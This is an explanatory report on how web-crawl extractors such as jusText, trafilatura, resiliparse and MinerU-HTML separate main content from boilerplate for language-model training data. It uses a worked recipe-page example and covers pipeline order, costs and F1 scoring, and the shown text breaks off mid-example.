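# Boilerplate Extraction Errors in Web Crawls and Their Effect on Language Models

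## From web page to training text

The main content of a web page is the text the page exists to present. The rest is boilerplate, such as menus, footers, cookie notices and share buttons. An extractor is a program that tries to return only the main content, and a boilerplate extraction error is a mistake it makes in separating the two. These errors matter to developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because the public web is the largest source of text for training them, as Visokay, Pan and colleagues note in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). For the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), pages from a single web archive supplied 76.1% of a training mix of about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can read that much text beforehand, so developers use software to select which words to keep from each page.

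### A page and its tree

A web server sends a page as HTML, a text format in which tags mark each heading, paragraph, table and link. Tags can nest, so a program can read the file as a tree, called the Document Object Model (DOM).

Imagine a food blog, Hilltop Kitchen, with a page for lentil soup. A visitor sees this:

```
[logo]   Home   Recipes   About   Shop   Subscribe

Red Lentil Soup with Lemon

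This soup needs one pot and half an hour. Rinse the lentils
until the water runs clear, then simmer them with the chopped
onion for twenty minutes. Stir in the lemon juice at the end,
because long boiling turns it bitter.

Ingredient      For 2      For 4
Red lentils     100 g      200 g
Onions          1          2
Lemon juice     1 tbsp     2 tbsp

Related posts
Ten-Minute Flatbread
How to Sharpen a Kitchen Knife
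Five Days in Lisbon

(tiny grey type:) lentil soup recipe easy lentil soup best
lentil soup vegan lentil soup quick lentil soup lentil soup near me
```

The footer is an example of keyword stuffing: the owner put the terms there to lift the page in search results, and expects no one to read them. Underneath, the tree looks roughly like this:

```
body
  nav       Skip to content, Home, Recipes, About, Shop, Subscribe
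  article
    h1      Red Lentil Soup with Lemon
    p       This soup needs one pot and half an hour ...
    table   Ingredient, For 2, For 4 ...
  aside     Related posts ...
  footer    lentil soup recipe easy lentil soup ...
```

When a page labels its blocks this clearly, an extractor can simply keep the article branch and drop the others. But many sites use the same generic tag for every block, so the extractor has to guess each block's role from clues such as its length and number of links.

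### What Common Crawl stores

Crawling the web at scale is expensive, so most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that a non-profit of the same name has been building since 2007. Its latest crawl, released in November 2026, contains 2.2 billion pages and 382.14 TiB of uncompressed content. A growing part of the archive is machine-written. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

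Each crawl comes in several file formats, of which WARC and WET matter here. WARC files hold the raw response from each server, including the full HTML. WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has extracted from the HTML. A third format, WAT, holds metadata such as lists of links. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 84.78 TiB of compressed WARC files and 5.84 TiB of WET files.

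WET files are a convenient source of text without markup, but they keep most boilerplate. Common Crawl's *Get Started* uses Wikipedia's article on Saturn as its sample record. In the WET text, the title is followed by at least twenty lines of navigation, starting "Jump to content", "Main menu", "Main menu", "move to sidebar". Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes WET files as holding only "the body text of web pages", which is accurate if "body" means the body of an HTML file, including its menus.

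Common Crawl also cuts off large downloads, at 1 MiB before March 2025 and at 5 MiB since, so a long page can lose its ending before any extractor runs.

A WET-style dump of the soup page would read:

```
Red Lentil Soup with Lemon - Hilltop Kitchen
Skip to content
Home
Recipes
About
Shop
Subscribe
Red Lentil Soup with Lemon
This soup needs one pot and half an hour. Rinse the lentils until
the water runs clear, then simmer them with the chopped onion for
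twenty minutes. Stir in the lemon juice at the end, because long
boiling turns it bitter.
Ingredient For 2 For 4
Red lentils 100 g 200 g
Onions 1 2
Lemon juice 1 tbsp 2 tbsp
Related posts
Ten-Minute Flatbread
How to Sharpen a Kitchen Knife
Five Days in Lisbon
lentil soup recipe easy lentil soup best lentil soup vegan lentil
soup quick lentil soup lentil soup near me
```

Of its 114 words, 48 lie outside the recipe. "Skip to content" is a link for screen readers that most visitors never see. The table has lost its columns, and "Onions 1 2" now takes some working out. A good extractor, starting from the WARC file, would return this instead:

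```
Red Lentil Soup with Lemon

This soup needs one pot and half an hour. Rinse the lentils until the water runs clear, then simmer them with the chopped onion for twenty minutes. Stir in the lemon juice at the end, because long boiling turns it bitter.

| Ingredient  | For 2  | For 4  |
| Red lentils | 100 g  | 200 g  |
| Onions      | 1      | 2      |
| Lemon juice | 1 tbsp | 2 tbsp |
```

### The pipeline

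Extraction comes early in the pipeline, after fetching the page and before language identification, filtering, deduplication, tokenization, packing into sequences, and training. *Olmo 3* includes document counts for many of these steps, which give a sense of their relative scale.

The Olmo team began with 104 Common Crawl releases through the end of 2024, about 252.6 billion documents, and used an extractor called resiliparse to turn the HTML into text. The team then applied heuristic filters, which are fixed rules, to drop pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repeated text. A small classifier then identified each page's language so the team could keep only English pages. These steps left 38.8 billion documents.

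Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, made even larger cuts. Removing exact copies reduced the pool to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within the remaining documents. This took out 14% of the text but barely changed the document count, which ended at 9.7 billion, or about one in 26 of the original documents.

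The order of the steps varies between projects. *The Pile* (2021), an early open corpus, put language identification before extraction because its extractor, jusText, needs to know a page's language. This also roughly halved the computation, since the extractor ran only on pages classified as English.

Every later step works on the extractor's output, so the extractor's mistakes carry through the pipeline. Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReScraper*, argue that a conventional pipeline keeps a scraper "whose mistakes no later model can undo". This is almost literally true of lost content, the main text that the extractor wrongly drops, because no filter can restore the missing ingredient table. Leaked boilerplate, which the extractor wrongly keeps, is easier to fix later, and the Olmo team aimed its repeated-passage step at such headers and footers. But that step would miss the soup page's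 menu, which is about 50 bytes long, far below the 500-byte threshold.

### Next-token prediction and packing

After filtering, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and training begins. The task is always the same. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software scores it on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a sequence of T tokens, the quantity to minimise is

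loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The training loss gives every token the same weight, whether it comes from the recipe or the navigation menu, and has no term for whether a token is worth learning. If a model trained on thousands of blog menus gives "About" a probability of 0.9 after "Home Recipes", that token adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. If it gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.01 after "Five Days in", that token adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, so the model learns whatever helps with prediction, including how lemon juice behaves in hot soup, how menus are ordered, and that a list of unrelated titles tends to follow the words "Related posts".

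Models train on sequences of fixed length, but web pages vary in length. Developers usually handle this by packing, which joins documents end to end, normally with a marker between them, and cuts the result into equal windows. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used windows of 2,048 tokens for its test models. In one filtered Common Crawl sample described in *DataComp-LM* (2024), the median document had 451 tokens and the average 883. A window of 2,048 tokens would therefore often hold several unrelated documents. Some developers add intra-document masking, which stops the model from attending to earlier documents in the same window.

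### Where the disorder comes from

In a model's training data, a statement that long boiling turns lemon juice bitter might come just before text about Lisbon. Several different events could have produced that sequence.

The extractor may have kept the related-posts list. That would be an extraction error, since the text of the page was in good order. Dropping the ingredient table or running its columns together would also be an extraction error.

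The fault may also have been in the page already. Many blogs have monthly archives that put several posts at one web address, so the soup post might be followed by a travel diary. A flawless extractor returns both, since both are main content. Keyword stuffing can cause the same problem. An extractor can discard search terms in a footer, but if the owner of Hilltop Kitchen had worked them into the last paragraph of the recipe, a correct extraction would include them.

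It is also possible that the page and the extraction were both fine, and packing placed another site's guide to Lisbon next in the window. A marker normally shows the model that one document has ended, whereas leaked boilerplate and merged pages carry no such marker.

These breaks might have nearly identical words on either side, but they need different repairs. A better extractor can remove a menu from the middle of a document, but breaks caused by packing need masking. Evidence about one kind of break may also not apply to the others. For example, an experiment that replaces WET text with an extractor's output mostly tests extraction errors, because the breaks between posts on a monthly archive page remain in both versions.

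### Which extractor each corpus uses

The earlier corpora mostly skipped the choice. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, record that C4, RedPajama and the first version of Dolma all used WET files, while later projects went back to the HTML. Their list and the newer corpora together give this picture:

| Corpus | Year | Text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2020 | WET files |
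| The Pile | 2021 | jusText |
| RedPajama | 2023 | WET files |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | trafilatura |
| Dolma, first version | 2024 | WET files |
| FineWeb | 2024 | trafilatura |
| DCLM | 2024 | resiliparse |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | jusText |
| Blu-WERP | 2025 | jusText |
| Dolma 3 | 2025 | resiliparse |
| Nemotron-CC-v2.1 | 2025 | same recipe as Nemotron-CC |
| FLUX | 2026 | Apex |
| CORTEX | 2026 | resiliparse, with trafilatura |
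| CuraWeb | 2026 | resiliparse |

These choices were based on limited evidence. *The Pile* preferred jusText partly because trafilatura would have needed an extra step to remove boilerplate within the page. Three years later, Penedo and colleagues chose trafilatura because, on visual inspection, it left less boilerplate than the alternatives. Both teams judged by eye, and the software may well have changed in between.

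Speed explains much of resiliparse's popularity. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) ran extractors over the same 10,000 WARC files. Resiliparse took 6.63 hours and produced 279.4 billion tokens across all languages, while trafilatura took 47.33 hours and produced 136.7 billion. The researchers adopted their own extractor, Apex, which matched resiliparse's output in 4.31 hours.

Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia cared most about token yield, the amount of text a pipeline keeps from a given set of raw pages. In *Nemotron-CC*, they judged jusText and trafilatura equal in quality and chose jusText because it produced 28.6% more tokens that a quality classifier rated highly. That advantage seems to depend on the rest of the pipeline. When Li and colleagues put the same pages through DCLM's filters, jusText had the lowest yield of the extractors they tried, at 25 billion tokens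 against 27 billion for trafilatura and 39 billion for resiliparse.

The corpora of 2025 and 2026 mostly still use these tools. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses jusText, after a comparison with WET files, resiliparse and trafilatura. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia added three crawls from 2025 to its corpus with the same recipe, which implies that it used jusText again. *CORTEX* (2026) pairs resiliparse with trafilatura because resiliparse does not reliably recover details such as publication dates. *CuraWeb* (2026) follows the DCLM and FineWeb protocols, with resiliparse as the extractor, and gives comparability with established baselines as the reason.

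Using the same extraction program helps researchers make fair comparisons, but it also repeats that program's errors across datasets. The Olmo team went further and reused DCLM's extracted text wherever it could, so any passage that resiliparse dropped from those pages for DCLM is also missing from Dolma 3. It is hard to know how far this applies to commercial models because, as Penedo and colleagues point out, some companies crawl the web themselves and developers often guard their data pipelines as trade secrets.

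In September 2026, Yu and colleagues departed from all of these tools by training a language model to replace both the extractor and the filters. The model has 0.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It receives all the visible text of a page, including menus, with the lines numbered, and lists the lines to remove. It then keeps the remaining text as it is, edits it further, rewrites it, or discards the page. They have run it on 18 million pages, less than a hundredth of one monthly crawl.

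## How extraction tools decide what to keep

The extractors behind most open corpora are small programs with fixed rules. They contain no language model, so they judge a block's role only by its surface features. jusText, for example, would treat a paragraph of nonsense the same as a recipe if the two had the same length, links and share of common words. Because the tools use different features, they lose different text.

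### jusText

jusText dates from 2011 and comes from corpus linguistics. Barbaresi (2021), in *Trafilatura*, describes it as a tool that aims to preserve mainly full sentences, for people who build collections of text to study language. An ingredient table contains no sentences, which already hints at how jusText will treat it.

The program starts a new block at every tag that browsers normally display as a separate block, including paragraphs, headings, list items and table cells. Links and bold text do not start a new block. It then computes three numbers for each block:

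- its length in characters
- its link density, the share of those characters that sit inside links
- its stopword density, the share of its words that appear on a list of very common words, such as "the" and "with"

Sentences contain many stopwords, while menus and lists contain few. The program originally measured length in words. According to the changelog on PyPI, the Python package index, the developers switched to characters in August 2011 because words are hard to count in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Thai.

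The manual for a version in the Rust programming language, docs.rs' *justext 0.2.0*, lists the default thresholds, which match those of the Python original:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Highest link density allowed | 0.2 |
| Length below which a block is "short" | 70 characters |
| Length a block needs to be "good" on its own | 200 characters |
| Lower stopword threshold | 0.30 |
| Upper stopword threshold | 0.32 |
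| How far to look ahead from a heading | 200 characters |

In the first pass, jusText looks at each block in isolation and applies these rules in order:

1. If the link density is above 0.2, the block is bad.
2. If the block has fewer than 70 characters, it is bad if it contains a link and short if it does not.
3. If the stopword density is at least 0.32, the block is good if it has more than 200 characters and near-good otherwise.
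4. If the stopword density is between 0.30 and 0.32, the block is near-good.
5. Anything else is bad.

The second pass settles the short and near-good blocks by looking at their neighbours. The reasoning is that menus tend to sit next to other menus, and paragraphs next to other paragraphs. An issue on Polar, a funding site for open-source software, reproduces the Python code, which has four steps:

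1. A short heading becomes near-good if a good block follows within 200 characters.
2. For every other short block, the program finds the nearest good or bad block in each direction. If both are good, the short block becomes good, and if both are bad, it becomes bad. If they differ, it becomes bad, unless a near-good block lies between it and the bad one.
3. A near-good block becomes bad if the nearest settled blocks on both sides are bad. Otherwise it becomes good.
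4. A heading that has ended up bad in this pass becomes good if a good block follows within 200 characters.

The program returns the good blocks and discards the rest.

Now take the lentil soup page from Hilltop Kitchen. Suppose the menu is a list with one link per item, so that it makes six blocks. The recipe's paragraph is one block. The ingredient table makes twelve, because every cell is a block of its own. Here is one block from each:

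| Block | Characters | Link density | Stopword density | After first pass | Final class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recipes" (menu) | 7 | 1.0 | 0 | bad | bad |
| "This soup needs one pot ..." | 221 | 0 | 0.44 | good | good |
| "Lemon juice" (table cell) | 11 | 0 | 0 | short | bad |

The menu item fails the first rule. The paragraph has 41 words, at least 18 of which are stopwords, giving a density of 0.44. It would have passed with 14. The true density may be slightly higher, because the English list includes words not usually counted as stopwords, such as "village", "album" and "December" in the part shown on docs.rs.

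The table cell has no links and is too short for the stopword test, so jusText classifies it by its neighbours. The nearest block above it already classified as good or bad is the paragraph, which is good. The nearest one below is "Ten-Minute Flatbread", a link in the related-posts list, which is bad. Because the two classifications differ and no near-good block lies between them, jusText classifies the cell as bad. It classifies the other eleven cells as bad for the same reason. It keeps the title because a good block follows it, so it returns the title and the paragraph without the quantities.

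The keyword-stuffed footer also goes, as it should. It has 108 characters and no links, but hardly any stopwords.

jusText therefore has no rule against tables as such. It cuts them into pieces too small to assess and lets the surroundings decide. If the owner had written a long closing paragraph under the table, every cell would have had good neighbours on both sides, and jusText would have kept all twelve, one per line. In practice this seems to be rare. In the sample pages that Li and colleagues inspected, jusText generally removed tables altogether. Program code suffers for a related reason: a long block of it contains few English stopwords, so it fails the test that is meant to catch lists.

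The thresholds also make the result sensitive to small edits. If the owner deleted the first sentence of the recipe, the paragraph would shrink to 179 characters and become near-good instead of good. The nearest settled blocks would then be the menu above and the related posts below, both bad. jusText would drop the paragraph and the title, and return an empty page.

### boilerpipe's decision tree

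boilerpipe appeared in 2010 and uses much the same clues, but a learning algorithm chose its thresholds. In the paper behind it, Kohlschütter, Fankhauser and Nejdl, in *Boilerplate Detection using Shallow Text Features*, compared a small set of simple text measurements with more complex methods and found competitive accuracy at almost no cost. "Shallow" here means that the program can compute a feature without any analysis of grammar or meaning.

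The training data consisted of 621 news articles from 408 websites, with labels by human annotators. The algorithm started with 67 features and grew a decision tree, a nested series of yes-or-no tests. It then cut off branches that added little. Only two kinds of feature survived, word count and link density, which boilerpipe measures for the current block and its immediate neighbours. The whole tree fits in a few lines:

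```
Current block more than 33% links:           drop
Otherwise, if the previous block is at most 56% links:
    current block over 16 words:             keep
    next block over 15 words:                keep
    previous block over 4 words:             keep
    none of these:                           drop
Otherwise (previous block over 56% links):
    current block over 40 words:             keep
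    next block over 17 words:                keep
    neither:                                 drop
```

On the soup page, the tree drops the menu and keeps the title and the paragraph, as jusText does. It also keeps the table's first cell, "Ingredient", because that cell follows a 41-word paragraph. It drops the second cell, "For 2", because that cell follows a one-word cell. It drops the remaining ten cells too, so the extracted recipe ends with the word "Ingredient".

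Boilerpipe's lack of a stopword test also affects what it keeps. It drops the footer of search terms because the footer has 19 words and follows a list of links. If the owner had added another 22 terms, boilerpipe would have kept the footer because it would have passed the 40-word test. jusText would still have dropped it, because the longer footer would still have few stopwords.

These rules suit the news sites they came from, where the main content is a run of long paragraphs and the clutter is short and full of links. The package also includes a version for news articles with extra hand-written rules, such as one that looks for phrases like "User comments:" to find where the comments begin.

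### Trafilatura and its fallbacks

Trafilatura relies first on knowledge of how websites are built, and only later on statistics about the text. Barbaresi, who wrote the tool, describes a three-stage cascade.

The first stage, Trafilatura's own extractor, queries the page's tree for tags and attributes that publishing software commonly uses. Some queries find parts to delete, such as a division with the class "nav". Others find the likely container of the article, such as a section with the id "entry-content". The extractor tries a list of such containers in order and stops at the first that gives a usable result. Within the container, it deletes link-heavy divisions, lists and paragraphs in two rounds. If too little text remains, it searches the whole page for stray paragraphs, quotations, code and tables.

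In the second stage, trafilatura compares this result with the output of two other extractors, including readability, which scores branches of the tree and returns the best one. In the current code, readability's text replaces trafilatura's own if it is more than twice as long, or if trafilatura found nothing. It can also replace a result that looks malformed, which the code defines as having no paragraph text or more tables than paragraphs. A recipe page with one paragraph and two tables could therefore trigger a switch solely because of its tables.

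Trafilatura's other fallback is jusText, with looser settings than its defaults. The length thresholds fall from 70 and 200 characters to 50 and 150, and the stopword thresholds from 0.30 and 0.32 to 0.1 and 0.2. At 179 characters, the shortened soup recipe would pass with these settings, whereas default jusText kept nothing from the page. Trafilatura tries jusText when the text extracted so far is very short or still contains leftovers such as navigation or footer tags. If it finds leftovers, it normally uses jusText's version unless the existing text is more than three times as long.

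Under this last rule, a page can lose up to two-thirds of its text, and jusText's weakness with tables also affects the result. According to a comment in the code, the developers chose the ratio of three after trying values from two to four. They found that on every page where the ratio fell between three and four, jusText had wrongly replaced a longer and better extraction.

In the third stage, if the result is still too short, Trafilatura goes back to the original tree and collects any text it finds in elements likely to contain content. It skips this stage if the user has chosen to favour precision, which means less boilerplate at the risk of losing content.

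Unlike jusText, trafilatura is designed to handle tables. It tries to convert them to Markdown, a plain-text format that separates table columns with vertical bars, but Li and colleagues found that it can lose the contents of cells. Bulleted lists inside cells may be one cause. Unless the user has chosen to favour recall, trafilatura's code copies the list element but not the items inside it. A comment in the code marks lists in table cells as unfinished work.

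Trafilatura copies a code block whole only if it finds one of a few markers, such as a code tag or a parent with the class "highlight". Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *AICC* that code loses its indentation under rule-based extractors, which is a serious problem for languages like Python, where indentation affects what a program does.

A tool's settings also affect what it keeps. A set of notes on Weights & Biases' *246* compares two of trafilatura's modes. The mode that favours precision removed noise well but sometimes too aggressively, left stray vertical bars around table text, and often shortened titles of the form "a-b" to "a". The output of the mode that favours recall resembled resiliparse's and could contain obvious boilerplate. Trafilatura also includes reader comments by default, so two corpora made with it may differ in which parts of a page they include.

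### Resiliparse

Resiliparse makes far fewer decisions. Its manual, Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, describes a plain-text converter that returns all visible text in a page's body. An option called main_content adds rules for removing navigation blocks, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and invisible elements. According to Li and colleagues, these rules are simple checks on tags and text patterns, written in fast C++ code.

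The manual's example page has a navigation list, a main section, and a footer inside three nested divisions. With the option off, resiliparse returns all of them. With it on, resiliparse removes the navigation list, the footer, and a small "Link" beside the heading that the page's author had marked as hidden.

This design starts with the whole page and removes whatever matches its rules, so everything else stays in. That is why resiliparse keeps more text than the other tools, including boilerplate that its rules miss. On the soup page as written, it can remove the menu, the related posts and the footer by their tags, and keep the recipe with its table. If Hilltop Kitchen had used generic div elements with meaningless class names, those three sections would probably stay. In the notes on Weights & Biases, resiliparse similarly failed to remove noise inside the content.

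Invisible text is also difficult to remove. According to the manual, the program removes only the invisible text it can detect without rendering the page. If the owner had hidden the footer's search terms with a rule in a separate stylesheet, nothing in the HTML would distinguish them from ordinary text. A tool that rendered the page as a browser does could catch them, but this is hardly possible for web corpora because Common Crawl typically stores the HTML without the stylesheets.

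Resiliparse separates table columns with spaces. This keeps the cell contents, but Li and colleagues found that it can merge columns. The damage would be mild in the soup recipe, since a reader can still make sense of "Red lentils 100 g 200 g", but in a table of bare numbers, a lost boundary may be impossible to recover. Resiliparse can also preserve line breaks and preformatted text, an option its reference page lists as on by default, so it is more likely than jusText to keep code usable.

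### Learning the decision from examples

Rules like these need constant upkeep, because web design changes and each new rule can interfere with an old one. Researchers have therefore long tried to train models to decide instead. Web2Text, from 2018, used a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns across neighbouring inputs, to classify blocks from features of the page's tree. BoilerNet, from 2020, used a recurrent network, which processes the blocks in order, and took tags and words directly as input so that its designers did not have to choose features by hand. Neither became a standard tool for building training corpora. Li and colleagues think neural extractors have had little testing at the scale of those corpora because they are harder to run on so many pages.

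SWEb, a 2024 Scandinavian web corpus of over a trillion tokens, is an exception. Its developers first converted each page from HTML to Markdown, menus included. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on pages where people had marked the main content line by line. The model processes the whole page and gives each line a probability of belonging to the main content. The software keeps the lines above a threshold, and lowering that threshold keeps more of the main content but also more clutter. This method replaces a long list of special cases with labelled examples and one adjustable threshold.

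Working line by line is convenient, but the extractor's output then depends on the quality of the Markdown. If the conversion garbled the ingredient table, the model can keep or drop those lines but can't repair them.

### MinerU-HTML

In 2025, a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory extended the idea with an extractor that Ma and colleagues call MinerU-HTML and Liu, Peng and colleagues (*Dripper*, 2025) call Dripper. It uses a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, but the model doesn't generate any of the extracted text.

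The first obstacle is length. HTML is mostly markup, and the average page in Liu and colleagues' work comes to 44,590 tokens. In a sample of 14,000 Common Crawl files, 21.0% of pages exceeded 128,000 tokens. So the software begins by making a compact copy, which the researchers call simplified HTML:

1. It removes tags that rarely hold main content, including scripts, styles, headers and asides.
2. It deletes all attributes except class and id, whose names often hint at a block's purpose.
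3. It divides the page into numbered blocks wherever a browser would start a new line. It keeps each list and each data table together as one block.
4. It shortens long blocks, for example by keeping only the first 200 characters of a paragraph or a selection of a table's cells.

This reduces the average page to 6,960 tokens. The software also keeps a second copy, called mapping HTML, which has the same block divisions but contains the full text. To make this copy, Ma and colleagues apply only the block divisions to the original page, whereas Liu and colleagues also remove the unwanted tags and attributes.

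Next, the model labels every block of the simplified copy as "main" or "other". On the soup page, the aside with the related posts is already gone, which leaves five blocks: the menu, the title, the paragraph, the table and the footer. The correct output would be:

```
{"1": "other", "2": "main", "3": "main", "4": "main", "5": "other"}
```

An ordinary language model could break this format, skip a block or start writing a recipe of its own. MinerU-HTML prevents this with constrained decoding. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and normally any of them could come next. Here, the software blocks all tokens that the format does not allow. The braces, quotation marks and block numbers are therefore fixed in advance, and the model has a choice only where a label belongs. At that point just two tokens remain, and if their scores are z_main and z_other,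 the probability of keeping the block is

p(main) = exp(z_main) / (exp(z_main) + exp(z_other))

With scores of 3 and 1, for instance, the probability would be 0.88.

Finally, the software joins the blocks labelled "main" from the mapping copy into a smaller HTML page and converts it to a format such as Markdown. The soup paragraph has 221 characters, so the model would receive only the first 200, which don't include the words "turns it bitter". Those words still appear in the result because the text comes from the mapping copy.

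MinerU-HTML cannot invent text because its model outputs only a list of labels, and every word in the result comes from the page. ReaderLM-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, lacks this guarantee because it generates the whole article as Markdown from the HTML. Liu and colleagues note that it often produces repetitions or leftover tags on long pages. The ReScraper model from September 2026 also lacks the guarantee on pages it selects for rewriting.

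The guarantee covers only the wording, and the choice of blocks can still be wrong. Since a table is a single block, one mistaken label removes all of it. The clean-up before labelling can also remove content, which the model then cannot restore. This step seems likely to remove article titles that a site places inside a header tag, or ingredient lists inside an aside.

The training labels are another possible source of error. Liu and colleagues grouped pages from 107 Common Crawl snapshots by layout, took one page from each of about 40 million groups, and narrowed these to about a million pages, nearly all in English or Chinese. A much larger language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, marked which blocks were main content, and the small model learned to reproduce those labels. The researchers also discarded every page on which DeepSeek marked no main content. This is a sensible way to remove failed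 annotations, but it left the small model with no examples of pages with nothing worth keeping, such as error pages, so it may tend to extract text from those too.

### Running costs

The Web Content Extraction Benchmark, last updated in April 2026, lists how long various tools took per page. The last column below multiplies these times by the 2.2 billion pages in the latest Common Crawl release, assuming a single machine processes one page at a time.

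| Extractor | Time per page | Machine-hours for one crawl |
|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 28 ms | 17,000 |
| trafilatura | 97 ms | 59,000 |
| MinerU-HTML | 1,570 ms | 960,000 |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 10,410 ms | 6.4 million |

These figures are rough because speed depends heavily on hardware and settings. Liu and colleagues report that their extractor processes 3.08 pages per second on one Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work. That is about 325 ms per page, nearly five times as fast as in the benchmark. Even at that speed, a single crawl would take about 200,000 hours on one A100, and such chips cost far more to rent than the ordinary processors resiliparse needs.

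ReaderLM-v2 takes almost seven times as long as MinerU-HTML in the benchmark, and the difference in model size explains only part of that. ReaderLM-v2 also has to generate every token of the article it extracts, while MinerU-HTML generates only a few tokens per block, however long the block is.

Much of the difference in speed among rule-based tools comes from how many algorithms they run and how well they are programmed. In Barbaresi's tests, trafilatura with its fallbacks off took 3.9 times as long as a simple baseline, and 8.4 times as long with them on, though Barbaresi draws few firm conclusions from the timings. On a page with 100 paragraphs, the developers of the Rust version of jusText measured 11.1 ms for the Python version and 0.6 ms for their own. The two versions returned identical text on 919 of 925 test pages.

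### One decision for a whole template

Ma and colleagues found a way to avoid running the model on most pages. Websites usually build similar pages from a shared template. Hilltop Kitchen uses the same one for every recipe, so the menu, the title and the table sit in the same place in every recipe page's tree. Once the model has selected which parts of one recipe page to keep, the same selection should work for the rest.

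The software groups each subdomain's pages by the structure of their trees. From each group it selects one representative page, preferring pages with many kinds of tags and a deep, wide tree to cover as much of the template as possible. The model labels the blocks of that page, and the software translates the labels into rules about positions in the tree, such as "keep the table inside the article" or "remove the list inside the navigation bar". Ordinary processors can then apply these rules to the other pages in the group.

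This produced about 1.2 billion groups from 300 billion Common Crawl pages, so the model has to run on only 0.4% of pages. At 3.08 pages per second, that reduces the work from about 27 million A100-hours to about 108,000. The actual reduction is slightly smaller because the software still has to group all the pages and apply the rules to them.

Ma and colleagues report that the rules match the quality of running the model on every page. They describe a typical group as having thousands of pages, but 300 billion pages in 1.2 billion groups averages 250 pages per group, which means many groups must be much smaller. For sites with very few pages per template, the method saves little computation.

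Using a template rule also changes how errors spread. When jusText drops a paragraph for being 21 characters too short, it may well keep the longer paragraph on the next recipe. A template rule applies to every page in the group, so if the model mislabels the ingredient table on the one page it processes, every recipe loses its quantities.

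## What counts as main content, and how extractors are scored

An extractor that drops the ingredient table from a recipe has clearly made an error. Reader comments under the recipe are harder to judge, because a linguist might want them as samples of everyday English, while the developer of a recipe search engine probably would not. Whether keeping them is an error depends on the definition of main content. Bevendorff, Gupta and colleagues (2023) noted in *An Empirical Comparison of Web Content Extraction Algorithms* that the field has no clear-cut definition.

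### Rules and hard cases

Ma and colleagues wrote two principles for WebMainBench, the collection of annotated pages on which they test MinerU-HTML:

- Contextual integrity: annotators keep whatever is integral to the main article or the page's purpose, such as an abstract, and remove what stands apart from it, such as advertisements and links to related articles.
- Human-generated content: annotators keep what people wrote, including comments and forum posts, and remove what software added around it, such as timestamps, view counts and usernames.

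Both are necessary. On the lentil soup page, a person wrote the keyword-stuffed footer, so only contextual integrity removes it.

Other pages are less clear. The table below applies the two principles to six cases and compares the results with the annotator guidelines for an early competition, *CLEANEVAL* (Baroni and Sharoff, 2007).

| Case | WebMainBench | CleanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Reader comments | Keep the text, drop usernames and times | Keep, with commenters' names |
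| Forum thread | Keep the posts | Keep the posts, drop long quotations of other posts |
| Product page | Keep the description; price unclear | No specific rule |
| Category listing | Unclear | Drop links that are not full sentences |
| Author box | Keep on academic papers; unclear elsewhere | Keep the author's name |
| List of references | Keep | Drop if it is a list of links without full sentences |

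Cases are unclear when the two principles conflict. Software usually fills in a product's price from a database, but a product page makes little sense without the price. The same goes for a category listing, such as a shop's grid of saucepans, which may contain no human-written prose. An author box on a recipe page has the opposite problem, because a person wrote it but the recipe is complete without it.

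Liu and colleagues settled some of these cases in the prompt they used to label MinerU-HTML's training pages. They counted prices and specifications as main content because these define the product, and excluded product lists that give no attributes. They also excluded author names, except where the names describe the page's subject, as on a page about a book.

Annotators can disagree even when they follow the same guidelines. For *CleanEval*, Baroni, Chantree and colleagues had two people clean each page of a small development set, and the two versions were 94% similar on average. Many of the differences were in dates and links to related pages, which some annotators kept to be safe.

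### How the definition can change the winner

In *Multilingual Evaluation of Main Content Extractors for Web Pages*, Bournonville, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured how much the rule on comments affects scores. They found that comments made up 48% of the characters in the reference texts of Dragnet, a set of about 1,400 pages from blogs and news sites. They then removed the comments from the references and scored the same tools again. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is defined in the next part.

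| Tool | F1 with comments in the reference | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| trafilatura | 0.839 | 0.861 |
| Readability | 0.806 | 0.896 |
| boilerpipe | 0.773 | 0.838 |
| html_text, which keeps everything | 0.604 | 0.501 |

Trafilatura ranked first when the reference text included comments. When comments were removed from the reference, Readability moved into first place because it was no longer penalized for omitting text it is not designed to extract. Trafilatura's score rose less, probably because it extracts comments by default, and these now counted as boilerplate.

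### Measures of overlap

The simplest way to score an extractor is to treat its output and the annotator's reference text as bags of words and count the words they share:

precision = shared words / words extracted

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Leaked boilerplate lowers precision, and lost content lowers recall. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

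The reference text for the lentil soup page has 66 words. Suppose extractor A returns only the title and the paragraph, as jusText does with its default settings, and extractor B returns everything in the WET-style dump except the footer of search terms.

| | Extractor A | Extractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Words extracted | 46 | 95 |
| Words shared with the reference | 46 | 66 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.69 |
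| Recall | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The F1 scores are the same, but the texts end very differently:

```
A:  ... because long boiling turns it bitter.

B:  ... because long boiling turns it bitter.
    Ingredient For 2 For 4
    Red lentils 100 g 200 g
    Onions 1 2
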